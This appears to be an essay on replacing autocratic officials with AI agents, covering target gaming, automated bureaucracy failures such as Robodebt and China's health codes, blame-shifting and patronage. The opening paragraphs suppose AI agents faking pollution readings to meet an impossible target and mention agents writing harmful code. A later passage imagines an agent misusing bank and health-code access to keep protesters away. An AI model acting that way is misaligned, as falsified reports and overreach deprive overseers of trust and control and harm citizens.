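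The pressure created by an impossible task may carry over to autocracies better than the rates do, because autocracies often give officials targets they cannot meet. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain from starving villages based on those reports. An AI agent told to cut smoke by 30 percent without closing any factories might also find it easier to change the readings than to clean the air. Having no career to protect might not prevent this, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had none either.

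A ruler could reduce this risk by letting agents report that a target is impossible and rewarding such reports in training. He would then have to accept reports that his officials have learned never to give him. He would also need people to check the agents' work. In AISI's most serious case, a human reviewer stopped the harmful code by refusing to approve it. Replacing every official with an agent would remove such reviewers.

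## What automated rules miss without local knowledge

An AI agent that obeyed every order could still harm a ruler by applying his rules where they do not fit. In 2017 China's central government pressed cities across the north to replace coal heating with gas or electricity before winter. Officials in parts of Hebei province banned coal before the new heating worked, and some schoolchildren in Quyang county had lessons outdoors because the sun was warmer than their classrooms. That December the environment ministry told local governments to let people burn coal wherever the replacement was not ready. An official who disobeyed Beijing by quietly ignoring the ban for a month would have saved it an embarrassment.

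Discretion can help a ruler in less dramatic ways. A village clerk may hear that two families are quarreling over a ditch and persuade them to share the cost of moving it before either takes the complaint to the capital. A tax inspector may notice a detail that no form would record, such as a new truck in the yard of a workshop that claims to be bankrupt.

### Legible forests and legible people

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) explains why central records leave such things out. A government that wants to tax or conscript people first has to sort them into categories it can count, which Scott, a political scientist, called making society legible. In his best-known example, German foresters from the late eighteenth century replaced mixed woods with even rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first planting grew well, but later ones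 often did badly. The foresters' tables recorded only timber, so they had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile.

Scott used the Greek word *mētis* for practical skill that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. He argued that formal rules depend on it. Parisian taxi drivers sometimes protested by obeying every traffic regulation exactly, which brought the streets nearly to a standstill. Software that applied every regulation as written could have the same effect on a permit office.

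According to Scott, the worst disasters happened when an authoritarian state forced a simplified plan on a society too weak to resist. Such a state is slow to hear that a plan is failing, so it has more to lose if its officials stop quietly adapting the plan to local conditions.

### From the clerk to the programmer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes what happened to this kind of judgment when Dutch agencies automated. The clerks who awarded student grants once knew most of the applicants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. They also gave some women less than men, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s the clerks mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After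 a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone unless a student objected.

In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and judge their cases, while in a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the cases and staff maintain the software. Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion then passes to the people who turn the law into a program. For example, the designers of the student grant system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Because the software used their interpretation, the mistake could affect applicants across the system, not just those handled by one clerk.

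Laws written as "if this, then that" rules are the easiest to automate, and laws that require an official to weigh several interests are the hardest. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report that computers made 77 percent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decide about 90 percent of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. People handle the cases the software marks as possible fraud, and child benefit cases that involve another country. Other agencies reuse the income figure from the tax return, so one mistake can affect several of a family's benefits.

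Officials can keep some hidden discretion even when decisions are automated. Zouridis and colleagues cite research on inspectors who kept some of their freedom under such systems by acting strategically, and note that officials in complicated areas of law can still choose what to enter. If a ruler automates decisions but leaves people to enter the facts, officials may therefore keep bending the rules while their records look regular.

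Automation went further with traffic fines, because a camera records the facts without an official having to enter them. A Dutch policeman who stopped a speeding driver could once let him off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. After 1990, cameras and computers imposed fixed fines, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Police in the Chinese city of Foshan said that cameras at a freeway fork had caught 184,373 drivers in a period that began in March 2020, most of them for changing lanes illegally (Zheng, 2021). In April 2021 somebody posted a drone video in which 27 vehicles broke the rules within three minutes. One driver told China Daily that the road had no dotted lines to show where drivers in the left lanes could cross. The province sent a task force, and the police added dotted lines, clearer signs and an alternative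 lane. An officer standing at the fork would probably have suspected within an hour that the road design was causing the violations.

The usual fine was 200 yuan, so fining all those drivers would have brought in about 37 million yuan. Online rumors claimed 624,000 drivers and 120 million yuan. The police denied this, though China Daily's *Red light for misuse of traffic cameras* later reported similar figures as fact. The police had a reason to prefer a low number, but even theirs is very high for one stretch of road.

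### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government removing human checks. The welfare agency had long compared people's reported incomes with their tax records. When the two differed, a compliance officer usually looked for payslips or contacted the employer before deciding that the person owed money. These checks limited the agency to about 20,000 cases a year. In 2016 it automated the process and began opening about 20,000 cases a week.

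The new system spread a person's annual income evenly across the year unless he supplied better evidence. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost his job and honestly claimed a benefit of A$500 a fortnight until June. The system would divide A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in a year and treat him as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight he claimed for. If that income would have disqualified him, he would receive a demand to repay all 13 payments, or A$6,500, although he owed nothing.

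The government pursued more than 430,000 people for about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts before it stopped relying on averaged income in 2019. Staff had noticed the problem much earlier. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors that the agency was billing people for money they did not owe. People who work on such files know that casual workers' earnings vary, so Taylor could recognize the error without investigating.

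The calculation needed no AI, so Robodebt is evidence about removing human checks rather than about modern language models. The evidence is unusually good because a royal commission made ministers and officials testify in public and published their internal messages. Before that, some members of an appeals tribunal had ruled against the averaging method, but the agency did not appeal and the rulings stayed out of public view. An autocracy that ran a similar scheme could keep all of this secret, so the lack of a well-known Chinese Robodebt is weak evidence that none has happened.

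### Ten threats in a million people

Robodebt applied a bad rule to income, which the state could measure. A ruler looking for future rebels has to predict behavior. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this puts him in a "calibration dilemma". A prediction system scores people for risk, and somebody has to choose the score above which the state will act. If that score is low, the police catch more real opponents but also harass more innocent people, who may turn against the regime. Raising it spares some of those people but lets more opponents escape.

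In their example, a system with 99 percent accuracy scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. If it correctly classifies 99 percent of threats and 99 percent of everyone else, it finds about ten threats and wrongly flags about 10,000 of the other 999,990 people, so only about one in 1,000 flagged people is a real threat. The first and last rows of the table use invented error rates to show the effect of moving the threshold.

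| Threshold | Share of threats caught | Share of innocent people flagged | Threats found | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 5% | About 10 | 50,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | About 10 | 10,000 |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 6 | 100 |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that never flagged anybody would classify 99.999 percent of the population correctly and still miss all ten threats.

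Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A second check that also wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100, but made its mistakes independently, would cut the 10,000 to 100. A third would cut them to one. But the mistakes are independent only if the second check uses different information. Suppose the system flags a man because his house uses a lot of electricity at night. Another AI system that uses the same meter readings will probably flag him too, but a local policeman knows that the man is a baker. A ruler who replaces the policeman loses the person best placed to correct the system's mistakes.

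The problem is also much smaller when violations are common. If 3,000 of 10,000 factories exceed the smoke limit, a system with the same accuracy correctly flags 2,970 of them and wrongly flags 70 others. The dilemma is therefore a much stronger argument against using AI to find plotters than against using it to inspect factories.

A ruler may also decide to tolerate the false alarms. The authorities in Xinjiang detained enormous numbers of people without losing control of the region. Wrongful punishment probably does create grievances, as Anastasopoulos and Lian argue, but how much those grievances endanger a regime depends on whether the victims can act together.

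### What frightened people do not write

Reducing false alarms would require better data on people who oppose the regime, but repression makes such data scarce. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so the records used to train AI contain fewer examples of the dissent the ruler wants it to recognize. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, Yang found that AI became less accurate at censoring as repression increased, especially during political crises.

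Farrell (2023) describes an earlier draft of this research in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang started with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive material. Training on more censored posts hardly improved accuracy. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly, because people there wrote things that Weibo users did not dare to write.

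In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law doubts that foreign data can fill the gap. People inside China use puns and slang that may not resemble what people write abroad, and platforms still need human reviewers for ambiguous posts. Yang's result is compatible with this, since foreign data could help a lot and still leave many posts undetected.

Censors can also catch up quickly. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law writes that talk of "150 years old" spiked on Chinese platforms and then disappeared, and that one user's private joke about immortality never reached his colleague. New language may get past the software at first, but a protest that uses it has to spread before the censors learn the new terms.

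The problem may extend beyond censorship. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained software to represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it. They trained one version on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, and another on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The two versions associated very different adjectives with concepts such as democracy and collective action. A ministry that used a model trained on censored text to judge public opinion could mistake the effects of censorship for the public's views. Permit decisions are less vulnerable to this error because facts such as a farmer's acreage have little to do with his opinion of the government.

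### The health code and the end of zero-covid

China's health code replaced the judgment of thousands of local officials with fixed cutoffs. Local versions of the app assigned each person a color based on information such as travel history, test results and contact with infected people. The system was fast, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that it sent people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. They cite a Chinese news report from March 2020 about people who had to quarantine because location data from the phone network was wrong. A neighbor could have confirmed that such a person had stayed home, but the system didn't use information from neighbors.

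Human officials can become as rigid as automated rules when their superiors take away their discretion. In January 2022, a hospital in the locked-down city of Xi'an kept a woman who was eight months pregnant waiting outside, reportedly because her negative covid test was a few hours out of date. She lost the baby. The staff could see her condition, but they were afraid to break the rule. A ruler who punishes every exception may lose little flexibility by automating, because his officials have already stopped making exceptions.

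Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the sudden end of the zero-covid policy in December 2022 as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until the strain becomes too great and then abruptly loosens it. They blame rigid automated controls for much of the anger behind the protests that November. But the government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, before the largest protests, and a more contagious variant was making lockdowns costlier and less effective. Apart from abuses such as the red health codes given to bank depositors in Henan, it is hard to separate anger at the software from anger at the lockdowns.

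People also enforced most of the policy. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that the Chinese Communist Party relies on a dense network of neighborhood committees, local cadres and community police stations that existed long before its AI. The state added the health code to that network. The case therefore shows how an automated cutoff can go wrong, but not how a state would manage without human enforcers.

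### Courts that compare rulings

China's "smart courts" use software to make judges' rulings more consistent. Since 2020 the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar earlier cases in certain situations, such as when the law is unclear. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) describes tools that compare a judge's decision with past ones and warn of unusual results. The court said in December 2022 that AI may assist judges but must not decide cases for them, so these tools replace judges only partially at most.

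Uniform rulings appeal to the leadership because they make it easy to spot a judge who always favors the county's largest employer. But an unusual ruling may also be right. Suppose a moneylender sues 40 villagers over contracts that look ordinary, but the local judge knows that the lender's men forced the villagers to sign. If nobody dares to testify, the files will resemble those of thousands of routine debt cases, and the software will treat a ruling for the villagers as an anomaly.

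The software could also create the agreement among judges that it measures. Suppose judges side with employers in 70 percent of one type of dispute, and the software's warnings persuade half of the others to do the same. The figure rises to 85 percent, and next year's software learns from those rulings. The leadership might mistake the greater consistency for better justice.

### What better AI could recover

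Local judgment is not always worth saving. An inspector who can overlook a senseless rule can also take a 10,000 yuan bribe to overlook smoke, and the Dutch clerks used their freedom to pay women less. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) reports an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that automation makes citizens less dependent on the arbitrary will of officials, and so deserves support for the same reasons as the rule of law. In an autocracy, this would protect a farmer from the clerk but not from the ruler. The paper also cites research that found people more willing to obey laws and trust institutions where the rules are clear and consistently applied. A ruler might gain more from that trust than he loses when his clerks can no longer make exceptions.

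Language models also handle context much better than the software that Bovens and Zouridis studied. Scott's foresters and tax collectors simplified the world partly because their clerks could not process much detail. A model can read a 50-page file and a farmer's letter explaining why he missed a deadline. The same ability can also make repression more precise. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told TechCrunch that a language model could control information more efficiently and in finer detail than keyword filters and manual review.

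But a model that can make exceptions has discretion again, and the ruler has to decide how much to give it. If it forgives late taxes whenever a letter mentions a sick child, many taxpayers will soon write that their child is sick. A clerk who lives in the village can find out which of them are telling the truth.

How much better AI would help depends on where the missing fact was.

| Case | What the rule missed | Where the fact was | Could better AI recover it? |
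|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | People had earned their income unevenly | Payslips and employers' records | Yes, if the agency let it ask for them |
| Foshan's fork | The road confused drivers | The cameras' own records, as an improbable number of violations | Yes, if officials wanted fewer fines |
| The hospital in Xi'an | The patient could not wait | In plain view | Yes, if it had permission to break the rule |
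| The baker | His ovens ran at night | His neighbors and the local policeman | Only if somebody told it |
| The moneylender | His men had used threats | The memories of frightened villagers | Probably not |

In the first three cases, the information was easy to get, but the government had set up the process so that nobody had to act on it. A more capable model would not fix that by itself. Australia's welfare agency could have asked for payslips in 2016, as it had before, but that would have slowed the scheme.

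The baker's case is harder, but an agent could phone him, or the state could add his trade to its records. Asking another question costs the government little when AI does it, so the government could fill many gaps that Scott's officials had to leave. It would still need to know which questions to ask, while the policeman knew about the bakery before anyone thought to ask about it.

No one writes down what the villagers know because doing so is dangerous. They might tell a clerk about the moneylender if they trust the clerk to keep their names out of it. They would have less reason to tell an AI agent that logs every conversation for the ministry. Complete records make an agent easier to supervise, but they would also make it worse at learning what people are afraid to say.

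Local knowledge also goes out of date. A model that inspects factories well may have learned from thousands of reports by human inspectors who had walked around the buildings. If the ministry dismisses those inspectors, the reports stop, but owners keep changing their equipment and their tricks. The ministry could send a few inspectors to randomly chosen factories each year and compare their findings with the software's. That would catch a new trick once enough factories used it, but it would not replace an inspector who had known the same 30 factories for a decade.

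## Who is blamed when an automated official fails

Autocratic governments often set goals at the center and leave local officials to meet them. When the results cause an outcry, the center can punish the local officials and take credit for fixing the problem. If software made the decision, there may be no local official to blame or punish.

### Trusting Beijing, blaming the county

In China, local governments usually decide whether to make concessions to protesters or arrest them. The political scientist Yongshun Cai argued in *Power Structure and Regime Resilience* (2008) that this arrangement helps the country's leaders survive, because if a local government chooses badly, most of the resentment falls on it, and Beijing can step in on the protesters' side.

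Surveys in China show the gap in trust that this would produce. Lianjiang Li's *Political Trust in Rural China* (2004) found that many villagers trusted the central government's intentions but doubted its ability to make local officials carry them out. In a 2016 survey for Harvard's Ash Center, more than 90 percent of respondents were satisfied with the central government, but only about 70 percent with their township government.

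This gap could also have a cause other than blame shifting. People deal with township officials when they need a permit or lose a field, but they know the central government mostly through state media, which praise it. Cai's later review of the field, *The politics of blame avoidance in China*, notes that there is little research on whether blame-avoidance strategies work.

Other autocrats use the same method. In June 2018, after days of protest over a tax bill, King Abdullah of Jordan replaced his prime minister, and the new one withdrew the bill. Scott Williamson argues in *The King Can Do No Wrong* (2024) that such a ruler avoids blame more easily if he actually shares power than if he makes every decision himself, because the public blames whoever it thinks made the decision.

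Officials who are blamed for a failure can also publicly implicate those above them. In January 2020, as covid spread in Wuhan, the city's mayor told state television that he had needed authorization before he could release information. He offered to resign, but his explanation drew attention to his superiors. Replacing an official with software would avoid such interviews, but a leaked copy of the software's instructions could be just as embarrassing.

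### The red codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022 four small banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. In late May hundreds of people protested outside the banking regulator's provincial office. Chang and Luo reported in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (2022) that depositors arriving in June at the main railway station in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, found that their health codes had turned red. A red code barred them from public transport and public places. Two said that police had told them to go home. Others who had never left home got red codes when they scanned a Zhengzhou venue code from a distance.

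In the first official explanation, staff on the city's hotline blamed a problem in the "big data database", according to Global Times' *Scientificity and seriousness of health code must be maintained* (2022). Sixth Tone reported that an epidemic office in one district instead said red codes went only to people who had not reported their arrival three days in advance. The Global Times editorial found these replies inadequate. It noted that travelers without deposits in the banks had reportedly made the same trip without trouble, and called for convincing evidence if the fault really was technical.

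The city's discipline authorities published the findings of their investigation on 22 June. Officials had turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, 871 of whom were not in Henan. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* lists the people responsible and their penalties.

| Person | Position | Role | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of social governance in the city's epidemic command center | Made the decision | Dismissal from party and government posts |
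| Zhang Linlin | Feng's deputy and head of the city's Communist Youth League | Made the decision with Feng | Serious party warning and demotion |
| Chen Chong | Official working on social stability and health codes | Carried it out | Serious demerit |
| Zhao Yong | Official working on social stability and health codes | Carried it out | Demerit |
| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of the company Zhengzhou Big Data Development | Carried it out | Demerit |

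These penalties were disciplinary, and none of the five went to prison because of them. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* quotes a lawyer who said that legal liability was still an open question. The announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer lists.

The investigators said Feng and Zhang had acted "without authorization", which kept the blame within the city. Their finding may be true, but they were a city body with no power to discipline provincial leaders, so they were unlikely to report anything else.

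The authorities could blame people because people had chosen the targets, passed on the order and changed the codes. Provincial rules already governed when a code could change, so the authorities could present the episode as a few officials breaking a sound rule, without having to defend the software or give it up.

Some depositors' codes turned red again on 7 and 8 July, when about 400 depositors were reportedly planning to go to Zhengzhou. Some codes turned green within minutes of a call to the city hotline. The city's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during a system upgrade, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). The bureau may have been telling the truth, but a commentary in the party's newspaper, People's Daily, still demanded severe punishment for the person in charge.

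Blaming the software failed in June because the supposed error affected the depositors too precisely to seem accidental, and in July people openly disbelieved that explanation. The penalties did not end the dispute over the savings either. On 10 July depositors protested outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where men in plain clothes beat some of them. The next day the authorities announced that they would start repaying smaller depositors.

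Suppose an AI agent had done the same thing. The city might have told it to prevent large gatherings and given it access to bank records and health codes, and the agent might then have turned the depositors' codes red to keep them away, without anyone ordering the abuse. The authorities could still punish the official who wrote the instruction or granted the access, but he could reply that his superiors had asked him to prevent gatherings.

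### Rules that keep a person responsible

A rule in China's courts avoids this difficulty. *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), issued by the Supreme People's Court, bars AI from deciding cases however far the technology advances, and makes the human decision-maker accountable for every ruling. Judges may also decline to use the software, or stop using it. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

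Judges may have less freedom to ignore the software in practice, and a cautious judge will usually follow it. If he ignores its warning that a ruling is unusual and a higher court overturns him, the warning is on record as evidence against him. If he follows the software and it is wrong, he is still responsible, but he has the excuse that he ruled as other judges do.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failures of an automated system they barely control. The human "guardians" who confirm the output of Futian's digital employees could easily become moral crumple zones, since the government can punish them for mistakes they had no time to catch.

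That gives a ruler a reason to stop at partial replacement even when the software no longer needs help, because the ruler can still punish the person who signed. But guardians who see a colleague lose his job over the software's mistake may start checking every file, and the government would then lose most of the labor savings it had hoped for.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that governments can adopt AI without losing responsibility. They call arrangements in which responsibility is lost "ethics sinks", and attribute them to choices about how to design the technology and the institution around it. They recommend keeping clear human lines of accountability and ensuring that staff can verify the system's work. They write mainly about democracies, where those lines lead up to elected leaders. An autocrat could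 adopt the same remedy but hold only officials well below him accountable.

### Whom people blame in experiments

A survey of 1,098 Chinese citizens gives some support to the prediction that software would make a useful scapegoat. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, asked people to read about an administrative error and say how much they blamed the government. Respondents blamed it less if AI had made the error than if an official had. They also blamed it less when an official had made the decision with AI's help, so a government might benefit without fully replacing its officials. Respondents blamed the government more when they received information about how deserving the victims were. A government that controls the news could therefore protect itself by keeping victims' stories out of the news.

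People may blame an automated official less than a human one partly because they do not think a machine could have chosen to act differently. In six experiments, participants were less eager to punish discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, partly because they thought the algorithm had less free will.

The way a government presents its software may also affect who is blamed. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment in which the researcher sometimes gave an AI system a name, an age and a hobby. When participants thought the AI had a more human-like mind, they tended to blame it more and the company behind it less. If the same holds for governments, calling a program a "digital employee" might help protect the office that uses it from blame.

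However, Chinese respondents do not seem to want AI itself to be held accountable. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described to 978 participants a welfare office that used AI to calculate a subsidy, and varied who was accountable for the result. Participants considered the arrangement most legitimate when the office's own staff were accountable and least legitimate when the AI system was. The differences were very small. Trust was about 0.15 standard deviations higher when staff were accountable than when the system's developers were, and only 0.03 higher for human accountability overall than for AI accountability. But the scenario did not include a mistake, and people may care much more about who is responsible after losing money.

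American experiments suggest that relying on AI may not protect an official from blame. Participants read about a judge who gave a drunk driver probation. The man then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed the judge slightly more, by about 9 percent of the scale, if he had followed an algorithm's advice than if he had decided alone. In a later experiment with 1,423 people, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Some participants apparently thought the judge had failed to do his own job. The results may differ from those in China because the countries differ, or because people expect more personal judgment from a judge than from a benefits office.

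People can also resent automation without blaming anyone in particular. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed 1,198 people in Britain about taxes, welfare and bail. Each participant read descriptions of either officials or AI doing this work, and some versions included a warning about the risks.

| What participants read | Average sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
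|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI helps, with benefits only | About 4.5 |
| AI helps, but the government comes to depend on it | 5.43 |
| AI helps, but its decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |

Trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 when participants read only about the benefits, but each warning lowered it below the level for human officials. An autocrat can keep such warnings out of the newspapers, so citizens might see only the benefits until the system harmed them. Wuttke and colleagues measured control and trust rather than blame, and British voters expect a degree of control over their government that people in an autocracy may never have had.

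### Answers from people who may be afraid

Chinese respondents may not tell researchers what they think of the government. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that more than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50 and 70 percent in a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones.

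An experiment that compares two groups can still work when people are afraid to answer honestly, because both groups may be equally afraid, but fear can shrink the measured difference between them. Suppose people's real blame averages 6 out of 7 for an official's error and 5 for an AI's, but half of each group gives a safe answer of 2. The averages become 4 and 3.5, which halves the gap.

The comparison is misleading if respondents feel safer criticizing one version than the other. They may complain more freely about a clerk's mistake than about an AI program the leadership has praised, because the party itself punishes bad clerks. Suppose respondents' real blame is 5 in both cases, but a quarter of them report 2 instead in the clerk's case and half do so in the AI's. The averages would be 4.25 and 3.5, so AI would seem to reduce blame even though it only made respondents less willing to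 report it. This could partly explain Tao and colleagues' result.

### A scapegoat or a direct line to the ruler

In these surveys, people judge an isolated error that affects somebody else. But automated errors often affect many people, who can tell that they were harmed. Suppose a clerk's mistake harms 50 people and a program's mistake harms 5,000. Even if each victim blames the government 20 percent less for the program's mistake, the total blame is 80 times as large. The victims can also find each other and see that they all received the same wrong decision, as the depositors did.

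Blame also depends on which level of government runs the system. If one county wrongly refuses pensions, Beijing can dismiss the county leader, but if the same model wrongly refuses them in 100 counties at once, few people will believe that 100 leaders made the same mistake independently. Under China's guidelines, counties should use models supplied by higher levels of government, which would make it harder for those governments to deny responsibility.

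Russian elections offer some evidence that centralization shifts blame to the ruler. Beazer and Reuter (2019), in *Who Is to Blame?*, compared cities with elected and appointed mayors. Voters were more likely to punish the ruling party for a poor local economy where the mayor was appointed. The Kremlin can at least dismiss an appointed mayor, so software under central control might protect a ruler even less. But the comparison is indirect, since Russian voters could see who had chosen their mayor, while citizens may not know who runs the software used to refuse them a pension.

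Software is therefore most useful as a scapegoat for scattered mistakes that don't obviously help anyone, such as a miscalculated welfare payment. It is least useful when a decision plainly serves the government or follows from a program the ruler has personally promoted. The Emirati prime minister, for example, would find it hard to disown the AI agents he promised the public.

A ruler could try to keep central control while leaving the blame with local officials by supplying one model to every county and requiring each county leader to formally approve its settings. The county leaders would then have a strong reason to keep copies of the instructions they received.

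## State jobs and support for the ruler

Officials put up with blame partly because their jobs are worth keeping. A state job brings a salary, a pension and some standing in the town, and an official may lose all three if the regime falls. Many rulers therefore hand out state jobs and favors in return for political support, a practice called patronage. A ruler who replaced his officials with AI agents would no longer have to pay their salaries, but he could also lose their support.

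### The arithmetic of a small coalition

Selectorate theory suggests that a ruler can do without most of this support. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2020) define the selectorate as the people with an institutional say in choosing the ruler, such as the members of a ruling party. They call the ruling coalition the "winning coalition" and define it as the smallest group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. He has to pay its members just enough that they would not gain by defecting to a rival, according to *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk on the theory.

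Suppose a ruler divides a budget of 1,000 equally among 100 supporters, chosen from 1,000 candidates. Each supporter gets 10. A rival who took power would also need 100 supporters and could choose them from the same 1,000 people, so a supporter who defected to him would have a one-in-ten chance of a place that pays 10, and could expect 1 on average. If the ruler and his rival each needed only 20 supporters, each place would pay 50, but a defector would have only a one-in-fifty chance of getting one, and could still expect 1. Members of the smaller coalition therefore have more to lose by defecting, which makes them more loyal.

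A rival can improve his offer by promising a full share of the budget in his first year to anyone who helps him, but he cannot credibly promise to keep them on after that. The table assumes that supporters look ten years ahead and that the rival would share out the whole budget every year. The ruler then has to match an offer of a full share for one year and an uncertain chance of a share in the next nine.

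| Supporters needed | Full share of the budget | Value of defecting over ten years | Yearly pay that keeps each one loyal | Yearly cost to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 11 | 1.1 | 550 |
| 100 | 10 | 19 | 1.9 | 190 |
| 20 | 50 | 59 | 5.9 | 118 |

The ruler keeps whatever he does not have to pay, so he prefers the smallest coalition even though its members are the best paid.

People outside the coalition tend to do worse as it shrinks. Suppose a road costs 300 and is worth 5 to each person who uses it. A ruler with 100 supporters could instead give them 3 each, but they would rather have the road. If there were only 20 supporters, each would get 15 and would rather have the money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore expect leaders with larger coalitions to put more effort into good public policy. In *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, Hanson and Gallagher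 (2012) compare the theory with the developmental states of East Asia, which are a hard case for it because South Korea and Taiwan built schools and grew quickly under rulers who answered to few people.

AI agents could shrink a ruler's coalition if he needs some members mainly for the work they control. The head of the tax service has power because he could stop the revenue, and he would have less if software collected the taxes. AI might also increase the number of candidates for his post if the job no longer required an understanding of tax. With 5,000 candidates instead of 1,000, a member who defected to a rival could expect only 0.2 a year from him.

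### The people the ruler drops

The calculation leaves out the 80 people whom a ruler would drop in going from 100 supporters to 20. A rival is their best hope of regaining their lost income, and they know things a rival would pay for, such as which commanders dislike each other. In the example, the ruler keeps 810 a year with the large coalition and 882 with the small one, a gain of about 9 percent. An otherwise safe ruler would do better to keep the 80 if dropping them gave him more than about an 8 percent chance of losing power immediately.

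Ordinary clerks and inspectors were never in the coalition, but millions of them may have a reason to want the regime to last. In the basic theory, they have no way to act on that reason, or to act against the regime once that reason is gone.

A later version of the theory gives the public more influence by adding the threat of revolution. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that a threatened leader can restrict things that help people organize, such as freedom of assembly, or win people over with more public goods. The choice depends partly on the source of the leader's revenue. Leaders with oil income or foreign aid, which require little work from citizens, tend to choose restriction. AI agents might make other governments partly like oil states, but a government that collected its taxes with software would still need people to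 earn the money it taxed.

### Surveys of people on the state payroll

The best evidence that state jobs affect political support comes from Bryn Rosenfeld's *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy* (2020), which used survey data on employment histories in 27 post-communist countries. In the autocracies, careers in the state sector reduced support for democracy, especially among middle-class professionals. This may help explain why Russia became more autocratic in the 2000s while its middle class grew, though scholars had long expected a growing middle class to demand democracy.

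In *The Autocratic Middle Class*, Rosenfeld counts people as middle class if they have some higher education and a white-collar job. According to Barnes's (2024) review, middle-class people across the book's 27 countries were more likely than others to support democracy, but in the authoritarian countries this was true only of those who worked in the private sector.

People who already like the regime might be more willing to work for it. Rosenfeld tested this in Russia and Ukraine. A survey of Russian undergraduates found that those choosing a state career supported democracy at the same rate as those heading for private firms. In Ukraine, a survey that interviewed the same people in 2003, 2004 and 2007 showed that middle-class people's support for democracy fell only after they joined the state sector. Both results suggest that holding a state job changes people's views.

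State employees also protested less. *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm* (Rosenfeld, 2017) examines the Russian demonstrations against electoral fraud in 2011 and 2012. It compares protesters with the general population, as epidemiologists do with people who have a disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state employees are 40 percent of a city's professionals but only 25 percent of the professionals at a rally. The city has 1.5 private-sector professionals for each state professional, but the rally has three, so a state professional is half as likely to attend as a private-sector one.

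Rosenfeld estimated that 90,000 more people would have protested if professionals in state jobs had turned out at the same rate as those in the private sector. The difference remained after Rosenfeld controlled for ideology, so some of those who stayed at home probably disliked the government but did not want to risk their jobs. Their absence still helped the government. If AI agents had already taken those jobs, fear of losing them could not have kept people at home.

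These studies are limited as evidence about replacing officials with AI. Rosenfeld's definition of the state sector includes doctors and teachers as well as clerks and inspectors. Barnes warns against concluding that every state employee supports autocracy. And if people become less democratic when they take state jobs, dismissal won't necessarily reverse this.

Rosenfeld told Kempf (2021) in *Middle Class Support for Autocracies Podcast #32* that state workers whose living standards fall know whom to blame, while private-sector workers may not. But angry state workers tend to want a different ruler who will look after them better. After communism collapsed, privatization pushed many middle-class state employees into poverty, which made democracy harder to build. Mass dismissals could therefore endanger a ruler without making the country freer.

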